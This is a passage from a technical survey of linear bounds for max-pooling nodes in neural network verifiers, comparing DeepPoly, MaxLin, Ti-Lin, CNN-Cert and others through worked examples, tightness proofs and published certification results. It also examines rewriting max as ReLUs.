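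Ostrovsky and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a small convolutional network with two overlapping max nodes. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 7 on the output. A linear program with all the older planes together also gives 7, and one with the new planes gives 6.5.

For three inputs, the lowest of the three planes is the concave envelope. Four inputs can require a fourth plane. With upper limits 4, 3, 2 and 1, CNN-ABS uses λ = 0, 1 and 3 but omits λ = 2, the value Ti-Lin uses. At the point (1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0), the three CNN-ABS planes give upper bounds of 3.6, 3.4 and 3.4, while the Ti-Lin plane gives 3.2. Adding the missing planes would be easy, since each needs only another value of λ.

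3DCertify, a 2021 verifier for networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds, computes its candidate planes with the double description method instead of taking them from a formula. This general algorithm converts between the corner points of a polyhedron and the inequalities for its faces. According to the 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues, 3DCertify computes the upper bound that results from each candidate plane and keeps the best one.

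In the running example, the upper faces are the planes for λ = 0, 1 and 2. Their highest values over the box are 6, 4 and 3, so the plane 2 + x₁/3 is best by that criterion. A different plane can be best if the comparison accounts for how x₁, x₂ and x₃ depend on earlier layers.

### Hybrid-Lin

Hybrid-Lin, from the same 2025 paper, switches between MaxLin and Ti-Lin and is meant for max pooling after a ReLU layer. It uses MaxLin's plane if any ReLU feeding the max node is unstable and bounded by the usual sloped upper line, and Ti-Lin's plane if all of those ReLUs have exact bounds. Both planes are sound for the same limits, so any rule for switching between them is also sound.

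Suppose the three inputs in the running example are ReLUs whose arguments lie in [−1, 3], [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The first ReLU is unstable, so Hybrid-Lin uses m ≤ 2 + x₁/3. Branch and bound may later split this ReLU at 0. In the branch where its argument is at least 0, all three ReLUs are exact and the upper limits of the max node's inputs are still 3, 2 and 1, but Hybrid-Lin now uses m ≤ 1 + 2x₁/3 + x₂/2.

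### The upper bounds compared on one example

The table gives each upper bound's value at the bottom corner, the centre and the top corner of the box with upper limits 3, 2 and 1.

| Method | Upper bound | (0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1, 0.5) | (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | – | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| DeepPoly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MaxLin | 2 + x₁/3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Ti-Lin | 1 + 2x₁/3 + x₂/2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
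| CNN-Cert | 1 + 2x₁/3 + x₂/2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Planet | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| CNN-ABS | lowest of the planes for λ = 0, 1 and 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

The heights alone don't determine which plane gives the best result, because the backward pass combines the plane with other terms before it computes a number. Suppose the rest of the network subtracts some of the inputs from m, and the three inputs vary independently. The planes then give these upper bounds on the output:

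| Output | True maximum | DeepPoly | MaxLin | Ti-Lin | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| m − x₁ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| m − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| m − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Planet's plane gives the worst bound on m alone, but its bound is exact when the network subtracts all three inputs, because the terms cancel. A linear program with CNN-ABS's three planes gives the true maximum in every row.

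### Choosing an input for the lower bound

DeepPoly's lower bound is the input with the highest lower limit, lᵢ. Ti-Lin and MaxLin use the input with the highest midpoint, (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2. Both rules are sound because no input exceeds the maximum. If each input is spread evenly over its range, the midpoint rule picks the input that is largest on average.

In the running example, the midpoints are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so Ti-Lin and MaxLin use m ≥ x₁. All three lower limits are 0, so DeepPoly's rule does not decide between the inputs. An implementation that chose x₃ would get a lower bound of at most 1, although m can reach 3.

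The two rules can disagree when one input has a wide range and another has a narrow range that starts higher. Take x₁ in [0, 3] and x₂ in [1, 1.5] again. DeepPoly's rule picks x₂, which has the higher lower limit, and the midpoint rule picks x₁, which has the higher midpoint (1.5, compared with 1.25). DeepPoly's choice gives a better lower bound on m itself, because m ≥ x₂ ≥ 1 is exact, while m ≥ x₁ only gives m ≥ 0. If the output is m − x₁, the midpoint rule is better. It gives x₁ − x₁ = 0, which is the true minimum, while DeepPoly's rule gives x₂ − x₁, which can fall to −2.

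With DeepPoly's choice, concretizing right at the max node never gives a worse lower limit than interval arithmetic. The midpoint rule doesn't guarantee this, but the verifier can compute the interval limit separately and keep the better of the two.

### Computing the bounds and adding them to verifiers

DeepPoly, MaxLin and Ti-Lin need only a few of the largest limits. DeepPoly uses the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit, and MaxLin also uses the second-largest upper limit. Ti-Lin finds the three largest upper limits among k inputs, which Xiao and colleagues report takes time of order k log 3, so the time grows in proportion to the pool size. CNN-Cert instead computes sums over the k inputs, which takes time that grows at the same rate.

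Enumerating planes takes much longer, because the solid whose faces 3DCertify enumerates can have a corner point on its upper side for each of the 2ᵏ corners of the input box. The method may also have to evaluate each candidate plane. CNN-ABS's planes are quick to write down, but using them requires a linear-programming solver. The verifier solves two linear programs for each neuron it bounds, one for the minimum and one for the maximum.

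Any of the single-plane bounds can replace another in the same verifier, because they all take the same limits and return two linear functions. Xiao and colleagues first built Ti-Lin into CNN-Cert, and by 2025 they had added it to DeepPoly, alpha-beta-CROWN and ERAN, a verifier that can relax several ReLUs jointly. They built MaxLin into CNN-Cert, 3DCertify and alpha-beta-CROWN, and ran Hybrid-Lin with both CROWN and alpha-CROWN.

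3DCertify extends DeepPoly, and ERAN uses 3DCertify's bounds for max by default. Ostrovsky and colleagues added their planes to the bound-computing module of Marabou, a complete verifier that uses the commercial solver Gurobi to solve linear programs. CNN-Cert keeps the bounds as convolutions throughout the backward pass, which made it 2.5 to 11.4 times as fast as CROWN in its developers' experiments.

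alpha-beta-CROWN also has its own relaxation for max, which does not follow a fixed rule. Xiao and colleagues describe it as adaptive, since the verifier gradually optimises the bounds during propagation, and they note that this takes extra time.

λ could be optimised in the same way, because every permitted value gives a sound bound. In the earlier example with a = x and b = x − 0.5, MaxLin's plane (λ = 0.5) and Ti-Lin's plane (λ = 0) are the two faces of the envelope. Setting λ = 0.25 gives the average of the two planes, which yields the tighter bound of −0.25.

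## Which bound for max is tightest, by definition and by measurement

Xiao and colleagues have proved that Ti-Lin's bounds for max are the tightest possible, and that MaxLin's upper bound is also the tightest possible. The two theorems don't contradict each other because they define "tightest" differently. For max pooling after a ReLU layer, Ti-Lin and MaxLin are equally tight under both definitions. Their measured results differ, however, and which one gives better results depends on the verifier.

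### Three definitions of tightest

A pair of linear bounds is neuron-wise tightest if the volume between them over the node's input box is as small as possible. The function lies between the bounds and splits this volume into a part above it and a part below it, so each bound can be chosen separately. CROWN's rule for the lower line of a ReLU follows the same idea in one dimension.

The block-wise definition treats an activation layer and the max pooling after it as one block. Substituting the activation's lines into the planes for max gives two linear functions of the values before the activation. The bounds are block-wise tightest if the volume between these two functions is as small as possible. Xiao and colleagues introduced this definition in their 2024 paper on MaxLin because the neuron-wise definition ignores how neighbouring layers interact.

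Under the network-wise definition, relaxations are tightest if, once the backward pass has reached the input, no other choice would give the upper function a lower maximum over the input region or the lower function a higher minimum. Verification requires this kind of tightness, but no fixed formula for max can always provide it, because the best plane depends on the weights of the whole network, including what later layers add or subtract.

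In the special case where all weights are non-negative and the input region is a box, the output is largest when every input is at its upper limit. Any plane that is exact at the top corner of the max node's box then gives the exact upper bound on the output. MaxLin's plane and DeepPoly's constant are exact there, but Ti-Lin's plane usually isn't. Interval arithmetic is also exact for such networks, so the result has little practical value.

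Minimising volume makes sense because the least-volume bounds stay the best through one further linear layer, as Xiao and colleagues proved in 2022. That layer multiplies the upper bounds by its positive weights and the lower bounds by its negative ones, so the total volume is a fixed weighted sum of the individual volumes, and minimising each one minimises the total. However, volume measures the average error over a box, while the verifier's final bound is computed at the worst point of the input region.

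### The volume depends only on the centre of the box

The average of a linear function over a box equals its value at the centre, because its differences from that value cancel at points mirrored through the centre. The volume under a plane is therefore its height at the centre times the volume of the box. The volume under max is fixed, so the linear upper bound with the least volume between it and max is the one that is lowest at the centre.

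How low can it be? Let uᵢ and uⱼ be the two largest upper limits of an unstable max node. At corner A, xᵢ is at its upper limit and all other inputs are at their lower limits, so the maximum is uᵢ. At the opposite corner B, xᵢ is at its lower limit and all others are at their upper limits. The maximum there is uⱼ, because lᵢ ≥ uⱼ would make xᵢ the largest input everywhere and the node would be stable. The centre is halfway between A and B, so every linear upper bound L satisfies

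L(centre) = (L(A) + L(B))/2 ≥ (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2.

Xiao and colleagues use opposite corners in this way in their 2025 paper to prove that Ti-Lin is neuron-wise tightest. MaxLin's plane reaches the same minimum. At the centre, xᵢ is halfway through its range, so the height is

uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/2 = (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2.

This also makes MaxLin's upper bound neuron-wise tightest, though the conclusion appears in none of the papers. Ti-Lin and MaxLin also use the same lower bound, the input with the highest midpoint. No lower bound can be higher at the centre of the node's box, because the true maximum there is that midpoint. The volume between the bounds over the box is therefore the same for both methods.

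Many other planes tie with them. In the family of planes with parameter λ, exactly two inputs have a slope when λ is between the second-largest upper limit and Ti-Lin's λ. Raising λ by 1 in this range raises the constant by 1 and lowers each of the two sloped terms by 1/2 at the centre, so the height there stays the same. Above this range only one input has a slope, so raising λ by 1 raises the height by 1/2. Below it at least three inputs have slopes, so lowering λ by 1 raises the height by at least 1/2. DeepPoly's constant uᵢ is higher than the tied planes by (uᵢ − uⱼ)/2 at the centre.

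With two inputs, even CNN-Cert's upper bound has the least volume. For x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−0.6, 1.4], the upper planes of CNN-Cert, Ti-Lin and MaxLin all have height 1.2 at the centre, while DeepPoly's constant upper bound is 1.4. CNN-Cert's lower bound is looser: its value at the centre is 0.24, compared with 0.4 for the other methods.

With four inputs, as in 2 × 2 pooling, the differences grow. For lower limits of 0 and upper limits of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the heights at the centre are:

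| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ti-Lin and MaxLin | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| DeepPoly | 0.5 to 2 | 4 | 2 to 3.5 |
| CNN-Cert | −0.67 | 4 | 4.67 |

DeepPoly's lower bound has a range because its rule doesn't specify how to break ties. CNN-Cert's volume is about three times the minimum, mostly because of its lower bound.

### Ti-Lin and MaxLin differ at the corners

Let uₖ be the third-largest upper limit, and suppose it is above every lower limit. This is Ti-Lin's three-way case, in which at least three inputs can be the largest. The upper bounds then have these heights:

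| Method | Bottom corner | Centre | Top corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | uᵢ | uᵢ | uᵢ |
| MaxLin | uⱼ | (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2 | uᵢ |
| Ti-Lin | uₖ | (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2 | uᵢ + uⱼ − uₖ |

The heights at two opposite corners add up to twice the height at the centre. Ti-Lin's plane is lower than the other plane at the bottom corner, so it is higher by the same amount at the top corner. If the second- and third-largest upper limits are equal, the two planes coincide.

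No sound upper bound can have a lower peak than MaxLin's, because max reaches uᵢ. DeepPoly's constant has the same peak but usually more volume. If uᵢ, uⱼ and uₖ are all different, MaxLin's plane is the only one in the family with both the least volume and the lowest peak. That makes it a good choice when the verifier has no information about the rest of the network, but Ti-Lin's extra slope may work better when the verifier can account for which terms will cancel later.

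### Max pooling after an activation

Xiao and colleagues claim that MaxLin's upper bound is block-wise tightest if the preceding layer is a ReLU with the usual upper line. This is correct, but Ti-Lin's upper bound is again equally tight.

Take an unstable ReLU with argument z between l and u. At the midpoint of this range, the upper line has the height

u/(u − l) · ((l + u)/2 − l) = u/2.

This is also the midpoint of the ReLU's output range, [0, u]. A stable ReLU also maps the midpoint of its input range to the midpoint of its output range. The centre of the box before the ReLUs therefore maps to the centre of the max node's box, where both planes have height (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2. A plane with a negative slope couldn't go lower, because the backward pass uses the ReLU's lower line for a negative coefficient, and this can only raise the upper bound.

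The printed proof relies on a faulty step. It correctly evaluates the plane for max at (u₁/2, …, uₙ/2), but then replaces the result with half the plane's value at (u₁, …, uₙ). If the plane is c·x + d, the correct value is c·u/2 + d, but the replacement is c·u/2 + d/2, which omits half the intercept. For upper limits 3, 2 and 1, MaxLin's height at the centre is 2.5, but the proof's last line gives 1.5.

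Without this half, the proof in effect compares the bounds' heights at the top corner. MaxLin is tighter than Ti-Lin there, but DeepPoly's constant would pass the same test. The theorem is still true because MaxLin reaches the minimum, but it gives no reason to prefer MaxLin to Ti-Lin.

A numerical test in the same paper seems to contradict the tie. Xiao and colleagues drew random limits between −10 and 10 for 50 inputs with 2 × 2 pooling and computed the average volume of the block. MaxLin had the smallest volume in all three cases tested: ReLU with the usual lower line, ReLU with a random lower slope, and sigmoid.

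For ReLU, loose limits could explain the difference. In Xiao and colleagues' small example network for MaxLin, one ReLU output has a lower limit of −0.75, although a ReLU is never negative. The two inputs of the max node therefore have the ranges [−0.75, 3] and [0, 1]. At the centre of the block, MaxLin's bound is 2.2 and Ti-Lin's is 2.3. With the correct lower limit of 0, both bounds are 2. The loose limit affects MaxLin less, but correcting it helps more than changing the plane. The random test may have used similarly loose limits.

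For sigmoid, MaxLin has an advantage that the theorem doesn't cover. A sigmoid's upper line is never below the chord. When it is above the chord, it maps the centre of the pre-activation box to a point above the centre of the max node's box, and Ti-Lin's steeper plane rises more than MaxLin's between those two points. For example, if two sigmoids both have arguments in [−2, 2], their outputs lie between 0.12 and 0.88, and the least-area upper line passes through 0.53 at z = 0. At the centre, MaxLin's bound is then 0.88 and Ti-Lin's is 0.53 + 0.53 − 0.12 = 0.94. By this measure, MaxLin is never worse than Ti-Lin, and the two tie when the upper lines are chords, as they are for ReLU.

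### Certified radii on image classifiers

The published measurements of Ti-Lin and MaxLin come from the researchers who designed them. In the 2024 experiments, Xiao and colleagues put three bounds for max into the verifier CNN-Cert and kept everything else the same, including the lines for the activations. They used 15 steps of binary search to find each image's certified radius, then averaged the radii over 10 random images per network. They justify the small sample by citing an earlier finding that averages over 10 and over 1,000 images are similar.

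The tests covered 15 networks. Ten were convolutional networks with four to eight layers, five trained on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. Four were versions of LeNet, a small and much older design, with different activations. The remaining network, the largest, had about 700,000 neurons and classified images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The tests measured perturbations in three ways for each network, giving 45 settings.

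MaxLin had the largest average radius in every setting. Its biggest gains, 110.60% over CNN-Cert's own bound and 49.26% over Ti-Lin, were both on the five-layer MNIST network when every pixel could change. The median gain over Ti-Lin was about 15%, but the gains on the Tiny ImageNet network were only 2% to 4%. In most settings the three bounds took about the same time as each other, ranging from 10 seconds per image on LeNet to three hours on Tiny ImageNet.

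In a second set of experiments, Xiao and colleagues compared MaxLin with DeepPoly and 3DCertify inside the ERAN framework, mostly on the first 10 test images. MaxLin's gains were largest on Conv_Maxpool, an MNIST network, where its radius was 62.17% larger than DeepPoly's and 39.94% larger than 3DCertify's. On the other ten networks, its radius was between 14% and 35% larger than DeepPoly's and at most 6.13% larger than 3DCertify's. On LeNet with sigmoid, it was 1.43% smaller than 3DCertify's. With 10 images, differences of a few per cent could easily come from the choice of images.

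MaxLin's clearest advantage over 3DCertify is speed. 3DCertify took between 1.2 and 5.1 times as long because it searches through candidate planes. Since MaxLin's plane can be among those candidates, the similar radii suggest that the search improves the results little.

An older set of numbers makes the comparison between Ti-Lin and MaxLin less certain. The 2022 paper by Xiao and colleagues gives radii for networks with the same names and numbers of layers, also computed inside CNN-Cert. The values for CNN-Cert's own bound agree with the 2024 paper to the last digit, but those for Ti-Lin don't. These are the average radii when every pixel can change:

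| Network | CNN-Cert, both papers | Ti-Lin, 2024 | MaxLin, 2024 | Ti-Lin, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.01318 | 0.01837 | 0.02083 | 0.02569 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 | 0.02382 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.00108 | 0.00129 | 0.00147 | 0.00190 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 | 0.00106 |

In 25 of the 30 settings the papers share, Ti-Lin's radius from 2022 is larger than MaxLin's from 2024. On the four-layer networks, even DeepPoly's radii from 2022 are larger than MaxLin's. Ti-Lin's formula did not change in between, so something else in the verifier must have changed, possibly the lines for ReLU. If the 2022 runs of Ti-Lin and DeepPoly used better ReLU lines than the CNN-Cert runs, part of their reported gain over CNN-Cert did not come from their bounds for max. That would also help explain why Ti-Lin's largest gain over CNN-Cert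 was 235.54% in 2022 but 42% for the same setting in the 2024 data.

The choice of framework and test images matters at least as much. On the four-layer MNIST network, MaxLin's average radius was 0.0208 inside CNN-Cert and 0.0113 inside ERAN, so the bounds for max can be compared only within one experiment.

### Point clouds

The max nodes of a PointNet have far more inputs than those of an image classifier. Xiao and colleagues tested five PointNets on 100 objects from ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes, and let each point move by up to 0.005. All four bounds ran inside 3DCertify. The table shows the percentage of objects certified:

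| Points per object | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.73 | 74.03 | 74.03 | 74.03 |
| 32 | 54.88 | 58.54 | 58.54 | 64.63 |
| 64 | 32.56 | 40.70 | 36.05 | 47.67 |
| 128 | 4.55 | 11.36 | 2.27 | 14.77 |
| 256 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

MaxLin never certified a smaller percentage of objects than the other methods. For 64 points, the percentages correspond to 41 of 86 objects for MaxLin and 35 for 3DCertify, a difference of about six objects. MaxLin took 37 seconds per object on average, compared with 96 for 3DCertify. For 256 points, no method certified more than 5% of objects.

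Ti-Lin did worse than 3DCertify on the networks with 64 or more points, and on 128 points it also did worse than DeepPoly. In their 2025 experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a different selection of objects and got a different ranking. For 64 points, Ti-Lin certified 29.7% of objects, while DeepPoly and 3DCertify both certified 28.1%, a difference of one object. The 2025 tests on point clouds didn't include MaxLin.

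DeepPoly, 3DCertify and Ti-Lin all certified 88.3% on a 64-point network trained to have tight interval bounds. When training has made the bounds tight, the choice of plane for max may matter very little.

### Comparison with branch-and-bound tools

In one of the 2024 experiments, a single backward pass with a better plane surprisingly beat verifiers that split a problem into many cases. Xiao and colleagues compared MaxLin, with ordinary one-neuron relaxations for ReLU, with three nominally stronger tools: alpha-beta-CROWN, ERAN with joint constraints on several ReLUs, and MN-BaB, which combines such constraints with branch and bound. They used 100 inputs, five perturbation sizes between 0.0007 and 0.0011, and a single CIFAR-10 network.

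MaxLin certified up to 9.1 percentage points more than alpha-beta-CROWN and MN-BaB, and up to 3.0 points more than ERAN. It was up to 96.5 times as fast as alpha-beta-CROWN, 23.8 times as fast as ERAN and 14.1 times as fast as MN-BaB. When MaxLin also used the joint constraints for ReLU, its largest leads grew to 15.2 points over alpha-beta-CROWN and MN-BaB and 6.1 points over ERAN, but it then took about as long as MN-BaB.

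All four differences are close to whole multiples of 1/33, which would fit a sample of 33 correctly classified images with leads of one to five images. Xiao and colleagues describe the network's accuracy and robustness as low. A perturbation of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

The result is probably due more to how the other tools handled max pooling than to branch and bound. Splitting ReLUs doesn't settle which input of a max node is largest, so a loose bound for max can remain loose through many splits. The 2025 data from Xiao and colleagues are consistent with this. MN-BaB certified exactly the same percentage as DeepPoly did in a single pass on 12 of 13 image networks and slightly less on the other, so its extra computation apparently gained nothing on these networks.

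In the same experiments, Ti-Lin replaced the bounds for max in DeepPoly and in ERAN, and certified at least as much as the originals on every network. The largest gains were 39.4 points over DeepPoly and 7.1 points over 3DCertify, both on the eight-layer MNIST network.

### Ti-Lin overtakes MaxLin inside alpha-beta-CROWN

In the 2025 paper, Xiao and colleagues also compared the two planes directly by building both into alpha-beta-CROWN, with a 3,600-second limit on branch and bound. They tested each network on between 12 and 99 correctly classified images. Ti-Lin certified a larger share of the images than MaxLin on nine of the 13 networks and the same share on the other four, which reverses the ranking from 2024.

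The next table gives certified percentages for seven of the networks. Its last column comes from the separate experiment in which Ti-Lin ran inside DeepPoly, without branch and bound.

| Network | alpha-beta-CROWN's own bound | with MaxLin | with Ti-Lin | DeepPoly with Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 79.8 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 9.1 | 68.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 4.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 85.9 |
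| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 63.6 | 74.1 | 90.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 7.1 | 57.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

The largest gains appear on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, where Ti-Lin certified 78.6 percentage points more images than alpha-beta-CROWN's own bound and 28.6 more than MaxLin. That test used only 14 images, so the lead over MaxLin is four images. The result on the five-layer MNIST network is better evidence because it covers 99 images, of which Ti-Lin certified 85 and MaxLin 68.

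On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, the three percentages seem to come from different sets of images. MaxLin's 74.1% is 20 out of 27 images, the sample size used elsewhere in the paper, but no whole number out of 27 gives 63.6% or 90.9%.

The last column shows that something limited alpha-beta-CROWN in these runs. With the same plane for max, a single pass of DeepPoly certified 77.8% on the eight-layer MNIST network, while alpha-beta-CROWN, a much stronger verifier, certified 3.0%. Xiao and colleagues had to convert the networks to another file format for alpha-beta-CROWN. They say the conversion preserved accuracy but affected robustness, and they warn against comparing percentages across their tables. Whatever the cause, the low results for alpha-beta-CROWN's own bound are weak evidence about that bound.

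Since the verifier optimises this bound, it shouldn't do worse than any fixed bound in the set it searches. Either that set doesn't include the planes that Ti-Lin and MaxLin use, or the optimisation stopped too early.

The running times are also hard to interpret. On the seven-layer MNIST network, 98.9% of cases timed out with each of the three bounds, yet the average times were 8 to 12 minutes, far below the stated one-hour limit.

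These problems affect the comparison between MaxLin and Ti-Lin less, since both ran in the same verifier on the same converted networks. Xiao and colleagues attribute the reversal to a change in the ReLUs. Before any splitting, many ReLUs have a loose upper line, which is the case MaxLin is designed for. After splitting, more ReLUs are exact, so the neuron-wise tightest bound should do better. When they traced one property of one MNIST network through ten rounds of branch and bound, MaxLin had the better bound before the first split, and Ti-Lin overtook it in later rounds.

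Volume can't be the reason, because the two planes have the same volume whether or not the ReLUs are exact. Ti-Lin's second slope is a more likely cause. It keeps the dependence on one more input, which helps when terms cancel in earlier layers. More terms can cancel once the ReLUs in between are exact.

Hybrid-Lin, which switches between the two planes, gave tighter bounds than MaxLin with both CROWN and alpha-CROWN. Its rule depends only on the ReLUs that feed the max node, whereas an optimised λ could also account for the layers after that node.

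## Rewriting max as ReLUs

A verifier that has no relaxation for max can still check networks with max nodes, because the larger of two numbers equals one of them plus the amount, if any, by which the other exceeds it:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The maximum of two inputs can be written as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The ReLU adds the difference a − b when a is larger and 0 otherwise. This replaces the max node with a subtraction, a ReLU and an addition, and only the ReLU needs a relaxation because the other two operations are linear.

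### From two inputs to k

For more inputs, the comparison is repeated. A chain compares x₁ with x₂, then the winner with x₃, and so on. A tournament tree first compares the inputs in pairs, then the winners of those pairs:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = max(max(x₁, x₂), max(x₃, x₄)).

A chain and a tree of pairwise comparisons both need k − 1 ReLUs, because each comparison eliminates one candidate. The chain is k − 1 levels deep and the tree about log₂ k, so a PointNet with 64 points needs 63 levels with a chain or 6 with a tree. Some nesting is unavoidable because a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs can't compute the maximum of three or more numbers.

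*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) used such a tree to run max-pooling networks on Reluplex, an early complete verifier that supported ReLU but not max pooling. Its formula has a second ReLU, where l₂ is a lower limit of x₂:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − l₂) + l₂.

The argument x₂ − l₂ is never negative, so this ReLU only passes x₂ through the layer unchanged. A 2 × 2 pool then needs six ReLUs, three of which are always active and lose no precision.

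### Optimising the lower bound

With z = a − b, the lower line αz of an unstable ReLU gives

max(a, b) ≥ b + α(a − b) = αa + (1 − α)b.

This is a weighted average of the inputs, and alpha-CROWN can adjust the weight by gradient ascent as it does any other ReLU slope. DeepPoly, Ti-Lin and MaxLin bound max directly and have to pick one input in advance.

If the verifier computes the limits of a − b from the separate ranges of a and b, they are lₐ − u_b and uₐ − l_b. CROWN's default slope is then α = 1 when uₐ − l_b is at least u_b − lₐ, which means that the midpoint of a's range is at least as high as that of b's. The optimisation therefore starts from the midpoint rule of Ti-Lin and MaxLin.

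For the earlier pair x + 0.1 and 0.1 − x, the lower bound is 0.1 + (2α − 1)x. Gradient ascent can move α to 0.5, where the bound equals the exact minimum of 0.1.

With three inputs, where x₃ enters last, substituting both lower lines gives

m ≥ α₂α₁x₁ + α₂(1 − α₁)x₂ + (1 − α₂)x₃.

The weights add up to 1, and the two slopes can produce any permitted weights. Setting α₂ = w₁ + w₂ and α₁ = w₁/(w₁ + w₂) gives the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Slopes can also produce any permitted weights in longer chains and in trees. The only linear lower bounds on max that a verifier needs are weighted averages, so alpha-CROWN's search covers every useful one.

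### Bounding the difference instead of the inputs

After the rewrite, the verifier needs bounds on a − b instead of separate bounds on a and b. A backward pass that starts at a − b accounts for how a and b depend on the same inputs.

Take a = x and b = x − 0.5 again, with x between 0 and 1. The backward pass gives a − b = x − x + 0.5 = 0.5. The lower and upper limits are both 0.5, the ReLU is stable, and

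max(a, b) = b + (a − b) = a.

The relaxation is exact, so a − max(a, b) comes out as 0. The best combination of direct planes gave a lower bound of only −0.25.

The gain comes from the backward pass, not the identity. If we only subtract the ranges a ∈ [0, 1] and b ∈ [−0.5, 0.5], then a − b lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so the ReLU is unstable. Its upper line then gives m ≤ 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.375, which is the average of the two direct planes and gives −0.25 again.

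When the inputs to the max are outputs of unstable ReLUs, the backward pass recovers only part of the dependence between them. For h₁ = ReLU(s + 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(s), with s between −2 and 2, the true maximum at s = 0 is 0.5, and the direct planes give an upper bound of 2.25. CROWN's default slopes bound h₁ − h₂ within [−1.5, 2], and the rewritten node then gives an upper bound of 2. Optimised slopes narrow the range to [−0.75, 1.25] and lower the upper bound to 1.63.

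A tool's settings determine whether it reaches the lower of these figures. By default, auto_LiRPA optimises only the last layer's bounds, according to its *Bound Options*, so the limits of h₁ − h₂ would stay at CROWN's values. Luna also optimises the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds.

A verifier could also use the differences between inputs without rewriting the max node. It could bound these differences first, drop every input that is always smaller than another, and bound the max of the rest directly with a plane. For a pool of four, this requires bounding up to six differences, compared with three for the rewritten node.

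### The upper bound gets looser with each comparison

With two inputs, rewriting costs nothing on the upper side. The ReLU's upper line, with interval limits for the difference, gives a plane whose two slopes add up to 1, and this turns out to be CNN-Cert's upper bound. For x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−0.6, 1.4], the difference lies in [−2.4, 1.6], and

m ≤ x₂ + 0.4(x₁ − x₂ + 2.4) = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.96.

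No linear upper bound is lower than this plane at the centre of the box. Writing max(a, b) as a + ReLU(b − a) gives the same plane.

The third input brings the first loss. Take the box with lower limits 0 and upper limits 3, 2 and 1, and compare x₁ with x₂ first. Their difference lies in [−2, 3], so the upper line has slope 3/5:

max(x₁, x₂) ≤ x₂ + 0.6(x₁ − x₂ + 2) = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.2.

Call this maximum p. It lies in [0, 3], so p − x₃ lies in [−1, 3] and the second upper line has slope 3/4:

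m ≤ x₃ + 0.75(p − x₃ + 1) = 0.75p + 0.25x₃ + 0.75.

Substituting the bound on p gives

m ≤ 0.45x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 1.65.

At the centre, (1.5, 1, 0.5), this equals 2.75, while the best direct bounds give 2.5 and the true maximum is 1.5. The first relaxation puts p at 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the second multiplies that error of 1 by its slope of 0.75, which accounts for 0.75 of the total error of 1.25. The second relaxation adds the other 0.5.

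The order of the comparisons changes the result slightly:

| Compared first | Upper bound | (0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1, 0.5) | (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.45x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.75 | 3.85 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.45x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.15x₃ + 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.80 | 3.95 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.6x₁ + 0.27x₂ + 0.13x₃ + 1.47 | 1.47 | 2.70 | 3.93 |

Comparing the input with the largest range last works best here, because the first comparison then introduces a smaller error and the second multiplies that error by a smaller slope (0.4). No order reaches 2.5.

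These figures assume that the verifier uses the bound p ≤ 3. The interval rule for max gives this bound, but a program that converts the network beforehand can't apply the rule because it has removed the max node. Interval arithmetic on the converted formula, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), gives [0, 2] + [0, 3] = [0, 5], because it treats the two occurrences of x₂ as independent. A backward pass from p − x₃ gives a tighter result, but its upper bound on p − x₃ is still 3.8 instead of 3. With the range [−1, 3.8], the first bound in the table rises from 2.75 to 2.875 at the centre.

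For a 2 × 2 pool with upper limits 4, 3, 2 and 1, a tree that pairs x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ gives an upper bound of 4.17 at the centre. A chain that starts with the two smallest ranges and ends with the largest gives 4.01. Both bounds are looser than DeepPoly's constant bound of 4 and the 3.5 that Ti-Lin and MaxLin give.

One might expect a tree to be tighter than a chain because it is shallower. When all the ranges are equal, the opposite is true. Let every input lie in [0, 1], so that each comparison gives

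max(p, q) ≤ (p + q)/2 + 1/2.

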